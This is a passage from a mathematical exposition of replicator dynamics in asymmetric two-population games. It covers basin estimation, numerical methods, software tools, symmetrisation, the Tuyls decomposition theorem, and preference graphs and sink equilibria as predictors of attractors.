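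In the poker game, four of the nine squares contain closed loops, and in the other five play ends at a corner. To find out which square the flow settles on, one can check whether a strategy missing from a square would spread if a few players used it. Averages over a closed loop equal the values at its centre, the mixed equilibrium, so a missing strategy grows in the long run if it would earn more than the average payoff there. This happens in three of the four squares with loops, where row 3 spreads in two and column 1 in the third. The remaining square has rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3, and its centre is the equilibrium that Tuyls and colleagues found, with row shares (0.83, 0, 0.17) and column shares (0.32, 0, 0.68). Row 2 and column 2 both earn less than the average there and die out, so the four-dimensional flow ends up circling on a square that can be drawn in two dimensions.

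This worked because two strategies disappear. If all six survive, the squares can leave out the most important part of the motion. In the rock-paper-scissors game with payoffs for ties, varying the tie payoffs between −1 and 1 never changes which of two strategies is better against a given opponent, so the nine squares always show the same kinds of flow. But the interior motion can be regular, chaotic or drawn towards the boundary, depending on those payoffs.

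Projecting the flow onto two or three well-chosen axes usually brings back the crossing paths. It loses nothing, however, when the payoffs have a simple structure. Suppose that the ten rows are ten levels of investment c_i, and that each unit invested returns r_j against column j, so that a_ij = c_i r_j. Then

d/dt log(x_i/x_k) = (c_i − c_k)(r_1 y_1 + … + r_m y_m),

and a single number, the return per unit added up over time, determines the whole row mixture from its starting value. If the column player's payoffs have the same form, one more number determines the column mixture. Every trajectory of this 10 × 10 game then lies on a two-dimensional surface, though trajectories from different starts generally lie on different surfaces. When payoffs fit the pattern only approximately, the neglected part of each payoff difference accumulates in the log ratios, so the reduced picture becomes less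 reliable as time passes. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) pursues a related idea, using canonical coordinates to describe replicator dynamics through a set of parameters.

### The shape and the size of a basin

To map the basins of a 2 × 2 game, a computer can start a trajectory from each point of a fine grid and colour the point by its destination. With 50 points per axis, the square needs 2,500 runs. A 3 × 3 game has four axes and a 10 × 10 game has eighteen. Even after leaving out grid points where a population's shares total more than one, the 3 × 3 game needs 1.6 million runs and the 10 × 10 game needs about 10^20. At a million runs per second, the 10 × 10 game would take about 3.6 million years.

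Estimating only a basin's size takes far less computation. If N random starting states are independent and a fraction p of them lead to an equilibrium, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/N). This is at most 0.005 for 10,000 runs, whatever the number of dimensions. New code can be tested on the Stag Hunt, whose hare basin covers 0.7364 of the square. An estimate from 10,000 random starts should be within 0.009 of that about 95 per cent of the time.

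Random sampling can miss small basins. If none of 10,000 runs reaches a particular equilibrium, its basin could still cover up to about 0.03 per cent of the state space, at 95 per cent confidence. Drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each strategy and dividing by the total produces too many even mixtures. Taking the negative logarithm of each number first gives a uniform sample of the simplex. The Python package egttools has a function for this.

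When there are many strategies, even a correct uniform sample is unlike most real populations. In a 10 × 10 game, only about 4 in 10,000 starting states have a majority strategy in both populations. The resulting percentages describe what happens to thoroughly mixed populations, so someone studying established conventions should sample near them instead.

A basin's size is enough for some uses. According to Wellman and colleagues, Phelps and colleagues proposed using the size of a strategy's basin to measure its fitness in a computer search for new strategies. Judging how close a particular population is to tipping requires the boundary, which is still easy to locate along a single line. Given two starting states that lead to different attractors, a run from the midpoint shows which half of the line between them contains a boundary. Repeating this twenty times locates the boundary to within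 a millionth of the original distance, in any number of dimensions. A two-dimensional slice through the state space takes 2,500 runs, the same as the square, and shows a true cross-section of the basins.

### Running the equations reliably

The first precaution is to compute with the log ratios of the shares instead of the shares. Near a corner, some shares become extremely small, and their exact size determines how long play stays there. If a share should be 10^−20 but the solver's error leaves it at 10^−6, the strategy needs about 14 units of time to become common, instead of 46, once it earns 1 more than the majority. The simulated populations would leave the corner far too early, and the lengthening stays of Shapley's game could look like a regular cycle. In log ratios, the share of 10^−20 is −46, an ordinary number. To recover the shares, the program can subtract the largest log ratio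 from all of them before taking exponentials, so that no number becomes too large to store.

The next step is to run a game with a known answer, such as the one in Nashpy's *Use asymmetric replicator dynamics*. Row 2 earns 1 more than row 1 against column 1 and the same against column 2, and column 2 always earns 2 more than column 1. The row population therefore shifts towards row 2 only while column 1 is still played. From equal starting shares, row 1's share falls to exactly √2 − 1, or about 0.41421, which matches Nashpy's output.

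Where a conserved quantity exists, its drift measures the accumulated error. For rescaled zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, the sum given earlier should stay constant. It remains useful for zero-sum games without one, because its rate of change is known. In the poker game,

0.83 log x_1 + 0.17 log x_3 + 0.32 log y_1 + 0.68 log y_3

should rise at the rate 0.0075 x_2 + 0.22 y_2. A run in which it falls is wrong. In games without such a formula, one can halve the step size and compare, or run the solution backwards and see whether it returns to its start. For long runs in which the populations keep cycling, the alternating update described earlier is safer than a general-purpose solver.

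Deciding when to stop a simulation is hard. In the poker game, row 2 dies out, but its share shrinks by only 0.75 per cent per unit of time on average, so it takes about 92 units to halve. A small loop around the equilibrium takes about 25 units, so after several loops row 2 would still look like a permanent part of the mixture.

Low speed is also a poor stopping rule, because every corner is a rest point and trajectories slow down near all of them. The program should instead check whether the nearby corner is a strict equilibrium, and Hirota's test can then confirm that play will converge to it. Longer runs add little in Shapley's game, where the stays near corners lengthen so quickly that a run 1,000 times longer shows only about 18 more of them.

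Computed eigenvalues need the same caution. At an interior equilibrium they often lie exactly on the imaginary axis, and rounding can move them to either side. Song and colleagues, who check their formulas on a million random games per setting, count an equilibrium as attracting only if every real part is clearly negative, and set aside equilibria with a real part too close to zero. The program Dynamo uses a looser rule and labels a rest point stable if no eigenvalue has a positive real part. This is sensible shorthand for one population, but in two populations it would also label as stable the 3 × 3 equilibria that Hofbauer found to have a slow nonlinear instability.

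### What current software can draw

*Dynamo* (Sandholm, Dokumaci and Franchetti, 2012) is a set of documents for the commercial program Mathematica. *An Introduction to Dynamo* (Franchetti and Sandholm, 2012) describes four of them. Two draw single populations with three or four strategies, and two draw games with two strategies per population, for two or three populations. The paper also mentions the prism, the state space of 3 × 2 games, as a possible addition. A fifth document, added in July 2013, draws these games. With it, Dynamo covers every two-population game whose state space has at most three dimensions.

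Flows are harder to draw in three dimensions than on the square. Franchetti and Sandholm report that a regular grid of starting points gives poor results, so the user generally has to choose trajectories one by one. Colouring the background by speed is also not feasible. Rotating the figure with the mouse helps, especially with chaotic flows. Even on a flat triangle, a clear picture can take some trial and error. Franchetti and Sandholm's single-population example uses 14 hand-picked starting points, some given to ten decimal places, to make the separatrix visible and space the curves evenly.

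For a single population with three strategies, *EvoDyn-3s* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2018) is easier to use. It runs in a free viewer and calculates rest points and eigenvalues in exact arithmetic, which avoids the rounding problem. However, it does not handle two populations.

Programs that handle larger games mostly return numbers. Nashpy takes any pair of payoff matrices, a starting state and a list of times, and returns the strategy shares in both populations at each time, which the user must then choose how to plot. *DyPy* (2020), also for Python, simulates matrix games with any number of players and strategies, symmetric or not, and can repeat a simulation over a range of parameter values. *EGTtools* (2025), from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, combines replicator equations with simulations of finite populations and draws triangle diagrams. *GameSeer*, another Mathematica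 package, integrates and plots game dynamics, and its developers describe it as a beta version.

*α-Rank* (2019), a paper on ranking strategies in large games, notes that trajectory plots can show only three or four strategies at a time. The choice of which ones to plot can mislead. In the poker game, a plot of rows 1 and 2 against columns 1 and 3 would show closed loops around a mixed equilibrium, but not that a few users of row 3 would spread and break up the loops.

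## Can an asymmetric game be analysed through symmetric ones?

The state of a single population with three strategies can be plotted on a triangle, but two populations with three strategies each need four dimensions. Researchers have tried two ways of analysing two populations through one-population games. They can merge the populations, so that every individual plays both roles, or split the payoff table into two separate one-population games. Merging preserves the whole two-population flow but multiplies the number of strategies. Splitting avoids this increase but preserves only the equilibria.

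### One population in both roles

Separate populations are a good model for predators and prey, but Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) point out in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games* that they suit owners and intruders less well, because the same animal is sometimes an owner and sometimes an intruder. As in Selten's model, the animal needs a plan for each role, such as "fight as owner, give way as intruder".

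In the version that Hofbauer and Sigmund describe, chance gives an individual the row role with probability p and the column role otherwise. A plan (i, j) means playing row i in the row role and column j in the column role. Against an opponent with plan (k, l), it earns on average

p a_il + (1 − p) b_kj.

Symmetrising an n × m game gives a symmetric game with nm strategies. A 3 × 3 game becomes a 9 × 9 game, and its state space grows from four dimensions to eight. A 10 × 10 game becomes a 100 × 100 game, and its state space grows from 18 dimensions to 99.

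Let z_ij be the share of the population with plan (i, j). Adding up these shares gives the share x_i of individuals who would play row i and the share y_j of those who would play column j. Plan (i, j) then earns p(Ay)_i + (1 − p)(x·B)_j, so the ratio form of the equations gives

d/dt log[z_ij z_kl/(z_il z_kj)] = 0,

because every payoff term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If knowing an individual's row says nothing about its column, then z_ij = x_i y_j and all these ratios equal one. They stay equal to one, so the two choices remain independent. The states with this property form a surface of n + m − 2 dimensions, which Hofbauer and Sigmund call the *Wright manifold*. On this surface,

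dx_i/dt = p x_i [(Ay)_i − x·Ay]

dy_j/dt = (1 − p) y_j [(x·B)_j − x·By].

If p = 1/2, this is the two-population flow at half speed. Any other p makes one role adapt faster than the other, which moves the basin boundaries, as described earlier. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues instead have each animal draw its role independently, and two animals in the same role don't interact. This multiplies both roles' rates of change by p(1 − p), so p doesn't affect the basins.

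The merged game is more useful for proofs than for drawing. Biggar and Shames use a version for zero-sum games that goes back to John von Neumann, in which two players play the game twice and swap roles in between. This merged game is also zero-sum, and its one-population equation is simpler because the average payoff is always zero. They prove that the merged game contains the two-population flow, and use this to find the attractors of zero-sum games, which the next section describes.

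Tuyls and colleagues mention a smaller merged matrix in which each individual has a fixed role and pairs with the same role earn nothing. A 10 × 10 game then needs only 20 strategies. But the standard one-population equation would let buyers increase at the expense of sellers whenever buyers earned more. *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Replicator Dynamics in Asymmetric Two-Population Games* (Accinelli and Sánchez Carrera, 2011) defines a non-standard dynamic for a symmetrised game in which every Nash equilibrium of the original game still has a symmetric counterpart.

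### What happens off the surface

With two strategies per role, there are four plans, so the state space is a tetrahedron. The ratio K = z_11 z_22/(z_12 z_21) stays constant along each trajectory, and each value of K defines a saddle-shaped surface that spans the same four edges. The two-population flow is the flow on the surface K = 1.

On the other surfaces, people who choose row 1 are more or less likely than others to choose column 1. Let D = z_11 − xy measure this association, where x and y are the shares for row 1 and column 1. D is positive if K is above one and negative if K is below one. With equally likely roles, and time rescaled to match the two-population equations,

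dx/dt = x(1 − x)g + Dh, dy/dt = y(1 − y)h + Dg,

where g = (a1 + a2)y − a2 is the advantage of row 1 over row 2 and h = (b1 + b2)x − b2 is the advantage of column 1 over column 2. The terms with D describe hitchhiking. If players of row 1 also tend to choose column 1, the success of column 1 helps row 1 to spread. An interior rest point still needs g = h = 0, so the shares x* and y* are the same on every surface, and the rest points form a line through the tetrahedron.

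In games with a dominant strategy or two strict equilibria, hitchhiking changes little. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues find that either one plan takes over or almost every starting state leads to one of two opposite plans. In their model of territorial spiders, if injuries are severe enough, the populations end up with either "fight as owner, give way as intruder" or its reverse.

Hitchhiking matters in games whose two-population flow consists of closed loops. Near the rest point, the association makes the swings grow or shrink at the rate D(a1 + a2 + b1 + b2)/2, so the flow spirals outwards when D and the sum in brackets have the same sign and inwards when they have opposite signs. In Dawkins's courtship game, with the payoffs given earlier, the sum is 4. The table shows the plans at the rest point for three values of D and what happens to small swings around it.

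| Plan | D = −0.05 | D = 0 | D = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful if male, coy if female | 47.1% | 52.1% | 57.1% |
| Faithful if male, fast if female | 15.4% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| Philandering if male, coy if female | 36.3% | 31.3% | 26.3% |
| Philandering if male, fast if female | 1.3% | 6.3% | 11.3% |
| **Change in small swings per circuit** | −31% | none | +45% |

In all three columns, 62.5 per cent of the population would be faithful as males and 83.3 per cent would be coy as females. A researcher who measured only these totals could not tell whether the swings would grow or die out.

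The behaviour is the same far from the rest point. Gaunersdorfer and colleagues prove that if the sum is not zero, the trajectories on every surface except K = 1 spiral all the way in to the rest point or out towards the four edges. If the sum is zero, as in Matching Pennies, every surface has closed loops. Their biological example is a mantis shrimp that defends its cavity just after moulting, when it is too soft to fight. The shrimp can flee or bluff, and the intruder can attack or withdraw.

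They call the outcome of the courtship game highly unpredictable. On the surfaces where the swings shrink, the population approaches the line of rest points, but nothing holds it at a particular point on that line. Random fluctuations can push it along the line to surfaces where the swings grow. The population then stays near each corner longer each time, until chance eliminates some of the plans, and no one can predict which one will survive.

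Sexual reproduction can bring back the two-population flow. If one gene determines behaviour as a male and another determines behaviour as a female, recombination, which shuffles genes between generations, breaks up associations between the two. When Gaunersdorfer and colleagues add recombination to their equations, K tends to one from every interior state. The closed loops are therefore a reasonable model if recombination is strong, but not if individuals copy whole plans from one another.

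### Splitting the payoff table in two

Tuyls and colleagues start by treating each of the two payoff matrices as a separate one-population game. The *A game* uses the row player's payoffs, a_ij. The *B game* uses the transpose of B, so strategy j earns b_ij against strategy i. Both matrices must be square, so n = m. A state of a one-population game is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns the highest available payoff against that state.

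Their theorem concerns pairs (x, y) in which both players use strategies with the same indices, so that x_i is positive exactly when y_i is. Such a pair is a Nash equilibrium of the bimatrix game if and only if

- y is a Nash equilibrium of the A game, and
- x is a Nash equilibrium of the B game.

The column population's mixture comes from the row player's payoffs, and vice versa, as in the formulas for x* and y* with two strategies.

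The proof needs only the definition of equilibrium. In the bimatrix game, the row player's condition is that every row in use earns the maximum of (Ay)_1, …, (Ay)_n. This condition depends on x only through which rows it uses. Since y uses the same indices, every strategy used by y earns the maximum against y, so y is an equilibrium of the A game. Similarly, the column player's condition implies that every strategy used by x earns the maximum of (x·B)_1, …, (x·B)_n, so x is an equilibrium of the B game. Each step is reversible, so the converse also holds.

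In the concert game, A has 3 and 2 on its diagonal and B has 2 and 3. A single population playing the A game is at equilibrium if everyone goes to Bach, if everyone goes to Stravinsky, or if 2/5 go to Bach, where both choices give the same payoff (3 × 2/5 = 2 × 3/5). The B game has the same two pure equilibria and a mixed one with 3/5 at Bach. Of the nine ways to combine an equilibrium of one game with an equilibrium of the other, only three pair equilibria that use the same set of strategies. These are the three equilibria found earlier: both populations at Bach, both at Stravinsky, and the mixture (3/5, 2/5). Combining Bach from one game with Stravinsky from the other does not give an equilibrium.

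### Matching the labels

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an equilibrium in which the row player uses rows 1 and 2 and the column player uses columns 1 and 3, because the row and column numbers differ. It can be applied after renumbering the columns in both matrices so that the numbers match. In games without ties, such a renumbering always exists because every equilibrium uses equally many rows and columns.

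Tuyls and colleagues illustrate this with the game in which the column player can also stay at home and listen to the radio. If the column player stays at home, the row player gets 0.5 at either concert, while the column player gets 0.5 if the row player goes to Bach and 0.55 if the row player goes to Stravinsky. To make the matrices square, they add a dummy row that gives both players −1. With the columns in the order Bach, radio, Stravinsky, only the equilibrium at Bach has matching row and column indices. Swapping the last two columns reveals the other two equilibria. The column player does not choose the radio in any of the three.

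The dummy row also creates an equilibrium in the B game that is unrelated to the original game. If everyone uses the dummy strategy, all strategies earn −1, so nobody gains by switching. In the A game the dummy always earns less than the alternatives, so there is no equilibrium there and the theorem rules it out.

Tuyls and colleagues propose checking every numbering of one player's strategies, up to n! in all, which is 6 for n = 3 and 3,628,800 for n = 10. For n = 3, the three rotations of the column labels are enough. They pair each row with each column once, and whenever a row is paired with a column, the other two rows are paired with the other two columns. For a 10 × 10 game, solving directly for each choice of equally many rows and columns takes less computation than using the theorem, since it gives at most the 184,755 candidates counted earlier. The theorem is therefore most useful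 for small games, where a reader can find the equilibria by looking at a few triangles.

### Equilibria that have no partner

The one-population games can have more equilibria than the original. In the Leduc poker game from the previous section, the A game has one equilibrium, (0.32, 0, 0.68), and all interior trajectories lead to it. The B game has three: everyone uses strategy 1, everyone uses strategy 3, or the population mixes them as (0.83, 0, 0.17). Only the mixture uses the same indices as the equilibrium of the A game, and together they give the equilibrium of the poker game. Tuyls and colleagues report that renumbering gives the two pure equilibria no partner either. (Their tables for the B game print B itself, so its payoffs have to be read down the columns.)

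They also construct a game with a single equilibrium, in which all six strategies are in use.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The A game has equilibria at (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), (0, 1, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), while the B game has them at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). Only the two full mixtures use the same strategies, so the equilibrium of the asymmetric game is x = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and y = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). In both one-population games, the other two equilibria attract nearby states, so someone who looked only at the arrows showing the flow would focus on outcomes that are not equilibria of the asymmetric game.

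### What the split loses

The theorem says nothing about motion, and Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that the split is not a valid decomposition away from equilibrium. In the A game, the column population's shares change according to the row player's payoffs, which no real column player receives. The effect is clearest in Matching Pennies. The A game gives

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4y − 2),

so the mixture at one half repels, and the population ends up showing all heads or all tails. The B game gives

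dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2 − 4x),

so the mixture at one half attracts every mixed population. In the true flow, neither happens and the populations circle the centre forever.

| Game | Mixture in the A game | Mixture in the B game | Mixture in the two-population flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Pennies | Repels | Attracts | Closed loops around it |
| Leduc poker, rows and columns 1 and 3 only | Attracts | Repels | Closed loops around it |
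| Concert game | Repels | Repels | Saddle |
| Hawk–Dove | Attracts | Attracts | Saddle |
| Hawk–Dove with one side's labels swapped | Repels | Repels | Saddle |

The last two rows describe the same contest with one side's strategies renamed, but the renaming reverses the arrows in both one-population games.

With two strategies, the results from the A game and the B game can be combined to give the correct result for the two-population flow. If small deviations from the mixture grow at the rate α in the A game and β in the B game, the eigenvalues of the two-population flow are the two square roots of αβ. This follows from the eigenvalue formula given earlier, because α = a1 a2/(a1 + a2) and β = b1 b2/(b1 + b2). The mixture is therefore a saddle if the rates have the same sign, and the flow rotates around it if they have opposite signs. In the concert game, both rates are 1.2, so the eigenvalues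 are ±1.2. In Matching Pennies, the rates are 1 and −1, so the eigenvalues are ±i. With three or more strategies, the growth rates alone do not determine the eigenvalues.

Splitting the game into two one-population games gives the correct stability result for strict equilibria, because a pair of pure strategies with the same index is a strict equilibrium of the bimatrix game exactly when the strategy with that index is a strict equilibrium of both one-population games.

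The split does not show where the basins lie. Suppose that in the concert game 55 per cent of the row population and 50 per cent of the column population start at Bach. In the B game the row population would move to Stravinsky, because its share is below the threshold of 60 per cent. In the A game the column population would move to Bach, because its share is above the threshold of 40 per cent. Together these moves would lead to a mismatched corner, which repels in every direction. In the true flow both populations go to Bach, because their shares add up to more than 100 per cent.

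In coordination games, the basins of the one-population games give the size of the true basin only in the limits where one population is much faster than the other. In the game with the curved separatrix, all-strategy-1 attracts 0.8 of the segment in the A game and 0.5 in the B game. The area of its true basin approaches 0.8 when the row population is much faster than the column population, and 0.5 when it is much slower. For speeds in between, neither game gives the basin's size.

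### Later use and criticism

Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, apply the theorem to a different payoff table for Leduc poker, produced by players who had to learn which moves were legal. The A game has one equilibrium, at strategy 1, and the B game has three, of which only the one at strategy 1 matches. They therefore keep only the equilibrium formed by the first row and first column. The example is a weak demonstration of the method because the first row earns more than the other two against every column. With those two rows eliminated, the column player's best reply is column 1, which gives the same answer without any plots.

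The same paper combines the theorem with *heuristic payoff tables*, which list how many players use each strategy and what each strategy then earns. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretical Analysis for General Multiplayer Asymmetric Games* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) shows that the first paper's formula for reading payoffs from these tables is inaccurate. In the concert game with both populations split equally, a row player should expect 1.5 from Bach and 1 from Stravinsky, but the formula gives 1 and 2/3. It averages over all encounters in which at least one of the two players uses the strategy, instead of only those in which the player whose payoff it is calculating does.

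This criticism applies to the payoff formula but not to the theorem, which uses A and B directly. The formula's error shifts mixed equilibria. Applying the formula to both halves of the concert game puts the mixture at about (0.576, 0.424) instead of (0.6, 0.4). Pure equilibria don't move, because the formula is exact when everyone uses the same strategy, so the conclusion about poker still holds.

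Zhang and colleagues recover the exact payoffs by keeping separate counts for the two populations, and they use the coupled equations. This avoids the inaccuracy of the split tables, but the flow again has its full number of dimensions. Their method also covers games in which several members of each population interact at once.

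## Can the players' preferences over pure outcomes predict the attractors?

Merging the two populations adds dimensions, and splitting the payoff table does not preserve the flow. Another approach, which takes less computation, starts with only the n × m pure outcomes and identifies, for each one, which player would gain by switching strategy alone. These preferences restrict what the attractors can be, and in some classes of games they determine them completely.

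### Drawing the arrows

The *preference graph* has a point for every pure outcome and an arrow between any two outcomes that differ only in one player's strategy. The arrow points to the outcome that gives that player the higher payoff, or both ways if the payoffs are equal. Each arrow corresponds to an edge of the state space, and the flow on that edge follows the arrow.

In Battle of the Sexes, the row player gains 2 by switching to Stravinsky from (Bach, Stravinsky), and the column player gains 2 by switching to Bach. From (Stravinsky, Bach), either player gains 3 by switching alone. So each mismatched outcome has one arrow to (Bach, Bach) and one to (Stravinsky, Stravinsky), and no arrow leaves either matched outcome.

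A *sink equilibrium* is a set of outcomes that no arrow leaves and in which each outcome can be reached from the others by following arrows. The concert game has two, (Bach, Bach) and (Stravinsky, Stravinsky). A single outcome is a sink equilibrium exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because from any outcome you can follow arrows to such a set.

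Some payoffs tie in the version of Shapley's game given earlier. At (1, 1), for example, the column player earns 0 and would also earn 0 from column 3, so a two-way arrow connects (1, 1) to (1, 3), which is off the six-outcome cycle. Adding 1 to both players' payoffs at each outcome on the cycle removes the ties.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
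| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The graph has 18 arrows. Each of the three outcomes where both players get 0 has four arrows leading away from it and none leading to it. Each of the other six has only one arrow leading away, which goes to the next outcome on the cycle, for example from (1, 1) to (1, 2). Together, these six outcomes form the only sink equilibrium.

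*Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) points out that a computer can find the sink equilibria in time proportional to the number of outcomes plus arrows. An n × m game has nm(n + m − 2)/2 arrows, so a 10 × 10 game has 900. (The paper's formula counts each arrow twice.) Sorting each player's payoffs and keeping only the arrows between neighbours in the ranking reduces the 900 to 180 without changing which outcomes can reach which. A game of this size can have up to 184,755 rest points, and mapping its basins on a grid would take about 10^20 runs.

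The graph must include every profitable switch, not only switches to best replies. Biggar and Shames give a 3 × 3 zero-sum game whose only sink equilibrium is a single outcome. With only the arrows to best replies, a cycle of four outcomes also appears to be a sink.

### Faces that attract

The first general result linking arrows to attraction concerns faces, the parts of the state space in which each population uses only some of its strategies. Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull showed in 1995 that a face attracts all nearby states if no player can leave it by switching to a strategy with an equal or higher payoff. If no arrow leads from the face to row k, every row in the face has a higher payoff than row k against every column in the face. So when nearly all members of the column population use those columns, the share of row k shrinks exponentially relative to the share of every row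 in the face. The same holds for columns outside the face.

Conversely, a face with an outgoing arrow does not attract, because states on the corresponding edge move away along it, however close to the face they start. A single outcome is the smallest possible face, so this result extends the earlier theorem that a corner attracts exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. Abbadi and colleagues prove that faces without outgoing arrows also attract under every follow-the-regularized-leader rule, including rules under which a strategy's share can reach zero and later recover.

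The Leduc poker game from earlier sections shows how strict the condition is. All its interior trajectories approach the square with rows 1 and 3 and columns 1 and 3. But row 2 earns 0.64 against column 1, while row 1 earns −0.16, so an arrow leads from (1, 1) to (2, 1), outside the square. If a population near (1, 1) has a few users of row 2 and far fewer of row 3, row 2 takes over first. The state then moves far from the square before it returns, so the square isn't an attractor.

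### Every attractor contains a sink equilibrium

Suppose an attractor contains the outcome p, and an arrow leads from p to q. States near p on the edge between them must converge to the attractor, and they also converge to q, so the attractor contains q. An attractor that contains one pure outcome therefore contains every outcome reachable from it, including at least one whole sink equilibrium.

Every attractor contains a pure outcome, by the same volume-preservation argument that ruled out attractors in the interior. An attractor must include some states on a smaller face, and the part of the attractor on that face attracts nearby states on the face. The same argument shows that this part can't lie entirely in the face's interior. Repeating the argument on smaller and smaller faces leads to a corner, which is a pure outcome.

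Biggar and Shames proved in 2023 that every attractor contains a sink equilibrium, which implies that the number of attractors is finite. For two players, the graph also limits that number. Two sink equilibria cannot share a row, because an arrow joins any two outcomes in the same row and would lead out of one of the equilibria. They can't share a column for the same reason. Since attractors don't overlap, an n × m game has at most as many attractors as the smaller of n and m, so a 10 × 10 game has at most ten.

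An attractor must also contain the mixed states in the *content* of a sink equilibrium. The content of a set of outcomes is the set of states in which only those outcomes can occur, so x_i y_j = 0 for every outcome (i, j) outside the set. The content of Shapley's cycle is the six edges that join its corners. If every outcome can reach every other, the content of the sink equilibrium is the whole state space, so the game has no smaller attractor.

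A zero-sum game has a unique sink equilibrium. Biggar and Shames prove that its content is the only attractor and that it attracts every interior state. In one of their 3 × 3 examples, the sink equilibrium contains every outcome except (1, 1), so the attractor is a three-dimensional part of the boundary. Raising one payoff from 3 to 4 changes which strategies the Nash equilibrium uses but reverses no arrow in the preference graph, so the attractor stays the same.

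The theorem is less informative in the poker game. Its arrows form a single cycle through all nine outcomes,

(1, 1) → (2, 1) → (2, 2) → (1, 2) → (3, 2) → (3, 1) → (3, 3) → (2, 3) → (1, 3) → (1, 1),

so the attractor is the whole four-dimensional space. That is correct, but it does not reveal that two of the six strategies die out.

### When both populations switch at once

Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, disprove two conjectures about how sink equilibria relate to the attractors of the replicator equations. The weaker conjecture is that every attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and every sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. The stronger is that the attractors are exactly the contents of the sink equilibria. Biggar and Shames based both on a 2019 suggestion by Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras that sink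 equilibria might stand in for the attractors in general.

The stronger conjecture fails because each arrow represents a switch by one population, but both populations can switch at the same time in the flow. The following game shows this.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

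The only sink equilibrium contains seven outcomes, all except (2, 2) and (3, 3), which have only outgoing arrows. Two loops pass through (1, 1). One runs through (1, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1), and the other runs through (2, 1), (2, 3) and (1, 3).

In the 2 × 2 game without the third row and column, (1, 1) and (2, 2) both have arrows to (1, 2) and (2, 1). With x and y as the shares of row 1 and column 1, the flow is the same as in the earlier two-population Hawk–Dove example, so a trajectory that starts on the diagonal x = y close to (1, 1) converges to the saddle, where half of each population uses strategy 2. A quarter of all encounters there have the outcome (2, 2), which lies outside the sink equilibrium. An attractor that contains (1, 1) must therefore contain the saddle, so it is larger than the content of the sink equilibrium.

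Populations can leave the content even if they start slightly off the diagonal. If 1 per cent of the row population and 1.1 per cent of the column population start with strategy 2, and nobody uses strategy 3, the outcome (2, 2) rises to about 19 per cent of encounters. The row population then moves back towards strategy 1, and play settles near (1, 2).

Biggar and Papadimitriou call a state like (1, 1) a *local source*. It belongs to the content of a sink equilibrium, but there is a smaller game, not wholly inside the content, in which every unused strategy would earn more than the strategies in use. They prove that if a sink equilibrium has a local source, its content is never an attractor.

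### Two sink equilibria, one attractor

To refute the weaker conjecture, they needed trajectories that lead from one sink equilibrium to another. In a two-player game a single 2 × 2 square cannot provide them, so they chain together several copies of a 2 × 3 game. These payoffs give a game of the required type:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
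| **Row 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

In the square formed by columns 1 and 2, the outcome (1, 1) is a source, and a trajectory leads from it to a saddle P where both populations split equally. At P, columns 1 and 2 each earn 1. Column 3 would earn 2, so it spreads if a few players use it. A second saddle Q lies in the square formed by columns 2 and 3. At Q, two thirds of the row population use row 1, and the column population splits equally between columns 2 and 3. Those columns each earn 4/3, while column 1 would earn only 1. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that every such game without ties has a trajectory from the saddle that isn't a Nash equilibrium to the one that is, here from P to Q.

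In the full game, the outcome corresponding to (1, 1) belongs to one sink equilibrium. The saddle Q is also the starting saddle of a second copy, which leads to a third saddle R. From R, a trajectory runs to a corner with an arrow into the other sink equilibrium. This chain of trajectories connects the two sink equilibria, although no path of arrows does. Any attractor containing the first must therefore contain the second, and since attractors don't overlap, the game has only one.

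A trajectory that follows such a chain exactly never gets past the first saddle, because reaching it takes infinite time. But arbitrarily small disturbances, repeated often enough, can carry populations from the first sink equilibrium to the second. Sufficiently small disturbances can't carry the populations back, because they can't push them out of an attractor.

### A test that uses only 2 × 2 squares

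Local sources can be hard to find, since they may be mixed states anywhere in the content. Biggar and Papadimitriou therefore give a condition that rules out any escape and is easy to check. Consider every 2 × 2 square in which exactly three outcomes belong to the sink equilibrium, and let w be the corner opposite the missing one. Add up what the two players would gain by leaving w for the neighbouring corners of the square, counting a loss as negative. If this sum is never positive, the sink equilibrium is *pseudoconvex*, and in two-player games its content is then an attractor. (Their formal definition requires a negative sum, but their own example, Shapley's game, has sums of zero.)

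The condition concerns how fast the missing outcome spreads. Its share of encounters is the product of two strategy shares, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. When nearly everyone plays w, these two growth rates are the gains from leaving w. In the 3 × 3 game above, both gains at (1, 1) are 1, so the share of (2, 2) grows at a rate of 2. In Shapley's game without ties, one player gains 1 by leaving w and the other loses 1, because that player's arrow points towards w. The sum is zero, so the condition holds and the six-edge cycle is an attractor.

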